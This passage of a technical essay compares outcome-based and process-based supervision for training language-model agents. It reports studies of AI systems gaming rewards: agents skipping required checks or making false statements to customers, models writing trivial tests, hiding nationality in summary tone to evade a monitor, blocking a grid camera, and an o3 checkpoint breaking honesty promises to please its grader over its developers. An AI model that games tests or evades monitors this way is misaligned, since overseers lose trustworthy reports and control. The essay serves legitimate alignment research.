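This label does not reflect the broken rule, because a good route and a bad route to the same end receive the same label. A separate problem is that a correct label can be hard to attribute to individual actions. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) describes an agent that recovers from a failed tool call but later gives a wrong answer, so the successful recovery receives negative credit. As with REINFORCE, averaging over enough episodes corrects this if recovering raises the chance of a right answer.

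The number of episodes needed to detect a difference D in the average label grows as 1/D², by the formula used in earlier sections. A hard-to-attribute action takes many episodes to detect because its D is small, but no number of episodes is enough to detect a skipped identity check, because skipping it doesn't change the average label (D = 0).

The label can also reward breaking the rule. If 5% of genuine customers fail the identity check, an agent that always checks succeeds with 95% of them, while one that never checks succeeds with all of them. When half the episodes include the check, this difference reaches one standard error after about 40 episodes, and more data then strengthens the evidence for skipping the check.

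Whether a label reflects how the outcome was reached depends on what the labeller examines, not on the number of labels. A supervisor who reads the whole conversation and gives one verdict at the end can reject the second episode, but the learner would still have to work out which step caused the rejection.

### Successes that break the rules

Cao, Driouich and Thomas measured how often this happens in *Beyond Task Completion*, which evaluates customer-service agents on τ-bench. The benchmark mainly checks whether an agent reaches the correct end state. They added six checks on each successful episode: whether the agent followed policy, described the policy accurately, described the customer's data accurately, did what it said it had done, respected the customer's wishes and answered every question.

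| Model | Reported success, retail / airline | Success with all six checks, retail / airline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79 / 60% | 58 / 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61 / 48% | 27 / 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68 / 40% | 16 / 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the reported successes failed at least one check, and the extra checks reversed the ranking of Kimi and Mistral on the retail tasks. GPT-5 was the judge, but the researchers reviewed all 131 flagged airline successes by hand and confirmed about 94%. Many of the failures were false statements to customers, such as invented flight details, rather than forbidden actions. The evaluation doesn't show that training on final labels caused any of these failures, but a learner trained on the benchmark's own definition of success would be rewarded for them.

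### Right answers from wrong reasoning

In mathematics, the equivalent of a rule-breaking success is a right answer with a mistake in the working. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) made the first thorough comparison of outcome-based and process-based training in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The outcome-based version wrote 96 solutions to each problem and trained on those with the right final answer. The process-based version learned to imitate complete solutions written by people. Human raters then looked for wrong steps in 200 solutions from each version, all with right answers.

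At test time, each model again generated 96 solutions. The researchers picked one either by majority vote or with a reward model trained to predict whether the final answer was right.

| Training | How the solution was picked | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
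| Human solutions | Reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Reward model's scores | Reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |

The two kinds of training produced similar numbers of wrong answers, but final-answer training led to far more reasoning mistakes in solutions with right answers. The reasoning figures are rough because raters often disagreed. The 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if it counted only mistakes both raters marked, and 31.7% if it counted mistakes either rater marked.

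The last row is surprising because that model also learned without human step labels. The reward model was trained only on final answers, yet its step predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time and with the final-answer labels 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the reward model than working out the answer. In grade-school mathematics, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so final labels contain a lot of information about the steps. The researchers warn that this may not hold where bad behaviour helps the outcome, for example where manipulating users raises their reported satisfaction.

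Rewarding right final answers favours sound reasoning only if sound solutions reach the right answer more often than flawed ones. Suppose half of a model's solutions are sound and right 90% of the time, while the other half are flawed and right 20% of the time. About 82% of the right answers then come from sound solutions, so rewarding right answers makes sound reasoning more common. If the model has memorised the answers, flawed solutions may also be right 90% of the time, and the reward then no longer favours sound reasoning.

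This may explain why studies of newer models reach different conclusions. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that rewarding right answers also encourages correct reasoning, using another language model to check each chain of reasoning three times. By contrast, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, found that a model could reach right answers through unsound reasoning. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with rewards for right answers only and gave it up to 1,024 attempts at each problem from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. It produced at least one sound solution to 26.7% of the problems, but the share with at least one right answer was 31 percentage points higher.

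Some of the flawed solutions contained what Mang and colleagues call a "miracle step", where the correct result appears suddenly after working that doesn't lead to it. To find out where these results came from, they made the model answer without any working and looked at its 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was among them for 83% of problems with miracle steps and 63% of problems with other kinds of flawed reasoning. This suggests that the model had memorised the answers, though the researchers note that the link is only a correlation.

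Larger models also reached right answers by flawed reasoning. On 32 problems that the small model had solved only this way, GPT-5 did so in 4 of its 29 right answers and o4-mini in 12 of its 25. These rates are for 2025 models on problems chosen to expose the fault. In a physics example from *ContextRL* (2026), a model picked the correct option in a question about magnets after misreading two facing south poles as attracting each other.

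In programming, the final label usually comes from a set of tests, which may let wrong programs pass. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined 2,821 programs that had earned a reward but failed stricter tests. About 48% (95% interval: 36% to 60%) were actually wrong. The rest failed for other reasons, such as faults in the stricter tests. The study describes the result as selection rather than learning, since rewarding wrong programs doesn't by itself show that the model learned to write more of them.

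Mang and colleagues reduced the problem with a better final label. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem, and a small model learned to score whole solutions from 0 to 10 using that scheme. Training on these scores cut the number of miracle steps from 175 to 50 and raised the share of AIME problems with a sound solution to 62.6%. Each solution still received only one score, so the improvement came from examining the whole solution, not from labelling individual steps. However, 17.6% of the solutions with top marks still contained flawed reasoning.

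### Better attribution of the same label

Many methods assign credit to an action based on whether it changed the final result. *TACO* (2026), a method for training models to use tools, has the model answer before and after a tool call and credits the call with the difference between the two scores. A call that turns a wrong answer into a right one gets positive credit. This removes much of the noise from a final label, but a call that usefully confirms a correct guess gets zero credit because the score doesn't change.

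*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (Meng, Sun et al., 2026) applies a similar comparison to whole episodes. Its agent answers questions by searching for passages, reading them and checking claims. To judge one decision, the method restores two copies of the tools' state from just before it, then runs the agent's action in one and an alternative in the other. The same frozen policy finishes both episodes, and the difference between their final scores is one noisy measurement of the decision's credit.

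Replaying every decision would be expensive, so a predictor first estimates the credit d for each one. The method then replays a decision with a known probability q. If the replay shows a difference D, the credit becomes

d + (D − d)/q,

and decisions without a replay keep their predicted credit. Suppose the prediction is 0.2, the true difference is 1 and q is 0.25. The credit is 3.4 in the quarter of cases with a replay and 0.2 in the rest, which averages to exactly 1. The correction therefore removes the predictor's bias, but small values of q can produce very large individual updates. The alternative action must also be chosen without looking at the agent's own action, or the comparison can push the policy in the wrong direction.

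The final score addresses blindness because it is 1 only if the answer is right and the agent cites exactly the required evidence. Attribution is handled by the replays. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several linked facts, the agent met both requirements 36.8% of the time. A baseline that had the same access to replays but fitted a scoring model to them reached 33.0%, and an ordinary method without replays reached 31.0%. Both baselines trained on the same score, so the agent's higher rate is evidence of better attribution.

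After training, 54.4% of the agent's MuSiQue answers were right, but about a third of those had missing, extra or wrong evidence, which a label on the answer alone would not have detected. That fraction somewhat overstates the problem, since reviewers found a valid alternative chain of evidence in 27 of 120 such cases.

However, training with this method took about 15% more accelerator time than the ordinary method for the same number of generated tokens, and C3, another replay method, scored within a point of it on MuSiQue. C3 also did better at the largest computing budget the methods had in common. When Meng and colleagues corrupted 20% of the training labels, the score fell to 30.2%, because replays measure an action's effect on the label even when the label is wrong. Replays, like restarts, are impossible after an irreversible action.

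*Of Errors and Echoes* (2026) adds information that the final label lacks. A frozen judge model classifies each selected action by whether it introduced an error, inherited the consequences of an earlier one or repaired one. These judgements adjust the credit for each action alongside the final reward. The credit for repairing an error can't exceed the penalty for causing it, so an agent can't gain credit overall by making mistakes and fixing them.

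### Limiting how far ahead the agent plans

Labels that record only the final outcome are most dangerous when an early action can make a later reward easier to get. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this *multi-step reward hacking* in *MONA*. An agent gets a high return from a strategy its designers don't want, and the strategy depends on at least two steps, neither of which is enough alone.

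MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, replaces the expected future reward in an action's value with an overseer's judgement, so the agent maximises

immediate reward + the overseer's approval of the action.

The overseer estimates how useful each action will be later, without observing its consequences. The agent can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps that the overseer expects to help. The agent gets no extra reward for an early action that secretly sets up a later hack, because the later reward isn't credited to that action.

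Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small environments, giving both the same rewards for each step.

A language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program that had to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they were thorough. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write trivially easy tests. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but wrote better programs.

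A model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text. In the constructed data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Changing only the nationality changed its decisions. With MONA, the model did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

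In a simple grid, an agent earned a point for pushing a block into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected the block. An agent that planned far enough ahead obstructed the camera with one block and then pushed both blocks into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in one block, as intended.

Step rewards alone did not prevent the hacks, since every run had them. The source of the approval also mattered. When the researchers approved summaries in the loan task according to how well a frozen model's decision turned out, the agent learned to hide nationality in a form that the frozen model used, and the hack returned. Step labels estimated from restarts, described in an earlier section, have the same weakness because they come from the same final label.

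MONA's main drawback is that the agent misses good strategies the overseer doesn't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first took it for a blunder and only later called it brilliant, so an overseer would probably not have approved it beforehand. MONA also can't prevent a hack that takes a single step, such as writing a program that lists the answers the tests expect, and it leaves the agent with a reason to persuade the overseer that a bad action is good. The researchers considered MONA unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and proposed it for more capable ones. Their language-model experiments had only two steps, so they don't show how much MONA would reduce performance in long tasks.

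### Which added signals cure blindness

The refund example shows the difference between signals that add information about how the outcome was reached and signals that only divide up the final label. Suppose every genuine customer passes the identity check, so skipping it never changes the outcome.

| Signal added to the label on the database | What the agent loses by skipping the check |
|---|---|
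| More episodes with the same label | Nothing |
| RUDDER or another way of dividing the label among steps | Nothing, once its estimates are accurate |
| Replays or restarts scored by the same label | Nothing, on average |
| Checkpoint labels that record only progress towards the refund | Nothing |
| A final label that also requires a logged identity check | The whole reward |
| A judge of each action | A penalty at that step, if the judge notices |
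| MONA with an overseer who values the check | Approval at that step |

The first four signals can make learning faster, but only the last three can teach the agent to check identity. Each of those three supplies information that the final label lacks, but only about what it examines. Requiring a logged identity check wouldn't stop the agent from lying to the customer, and a careless judge might approve a check the agent invented. MONA also removes the incentive to prepare hacks that the overseer hasn't thought of, but it doesn't reveal them.

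### When two motives produce the same episode

Even a perfect record of every action may not show why a model behaved well. One model may have learned to do what its users want, and another to do whatever it predicts the grader (the process that scores its work) will reward. When the grader rewards what users want, the two models behave identically and receive the same labels, so training can't distinguish them.

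*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a way to distinguish the two by comparing behaviour. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set of documents, the grader prefers one kind of behaviour and the users or developers prefer the opposite. The other set reverses these preferences. The model is *reward-seeking* if a behaviour is more common in the copy trained on documents where the grader prefers it. Stating the preference in a prompt would be less reliable, because a capable model may recognise the test and give the answer it thinks the evaluator wants.

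The researchers first tested the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or developers, and confirmed that it could identify whose preferences a model followed. They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could finish the job only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

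| Version of o3 | Taught that the grader rewards finishing the task | Taught that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In each case, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite of what the grader rewarded, so the later version mostly followed the grader over its developers. The tendency to follow the grader also rose during training across 14 coding evaluations that used harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, though its strength varied between evaluations. Comparisons that didn't involve the grader changed much less.

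The results from Højmark and colleagues show that good behaviour during training can depend on what the model believes will earn a reward. Their method measures that dependence but doesn't remove it. If developers used its results as a training reward, the model might learn to anticipate that test as well. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of final labels, because it didn't compare them with step labels. A model could learn to please a grader of individual steps in the same way. The results also don't describe the released o3, which had safety training.

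### The case for supervising process

In a 2022 essay for Ought, a research organisation that was building an AI research assistant, Stuhlmüller and Byun made a general case for supervising process. They proposed dividing large tasks into pieces that people understand, and training a system to do each piece well instead of rewarding it for the final result. They argued that in long-range forecasting, policy decisions and theoretical research, outcomes arrive too late or not at all, so there may be no final label to learn from. They also saw a safety risk in optimising a measured outcome, because this favours corrupting the measurement once that becomes easier than doing the work.

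To illustrate the safety argument, Uesato and colleagues describe an assistant that is trained on users' overall satisfaction and could gradually steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead judge each action when it happens, a later change in their preferences can't raise the reward for the action that caused it.

Labelling each step takes much more work than labelling the final answer. In Uesato and colleagues' study, final-answer training used one to four tokens of human-provided text per question, while solutions written by people used hundreds. Labelling the steps of 1,560 model solutions required raters who understood the problems, and the researchers discarded about 20% of the data they collected because raters disagreed or the problems were ambiguous. In chip design, an outcome such as power consumption is easy to measure, but judging each design decision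 requires an expert.

A model can also game step labels. DeepSeek gave this as one reason for not using a learned judge of individual steps, and Mang and colleagues' study shows how such a judge can fail, since flawed solutions received top marks. Process supervision is safer only if judging a step is easier than judging the outcome. MONA also relies on this assumption, and its designers advise making each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately.

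Supervisors may reject good methods that they don't understand. Mang and colleagues warn that as the policy improves, a fixed scorer could give valid new reasoning too low a score. Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that training a whole system on one metric almost always improves that metric, and that such systems overtook more structured ones in computer vision and language processing. This creates strong commercial pressure to return to training on outcomes.

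Uesato and colleagues recommend final labels when the available measure of success is reliable and complete, and process supervision otherwise. A computer-checked proof meets that standard if the only aim is a valid proof, because the checker examines every step and the proof's validity doesn't depend on how the model found it. Checking only that a refund was issued is an incomplete measure, because the company also cares how the agent obtained it. The company can still avoid supervising every step by making the identity check a condition of success and letting the agent decide how to do the rest of the task.
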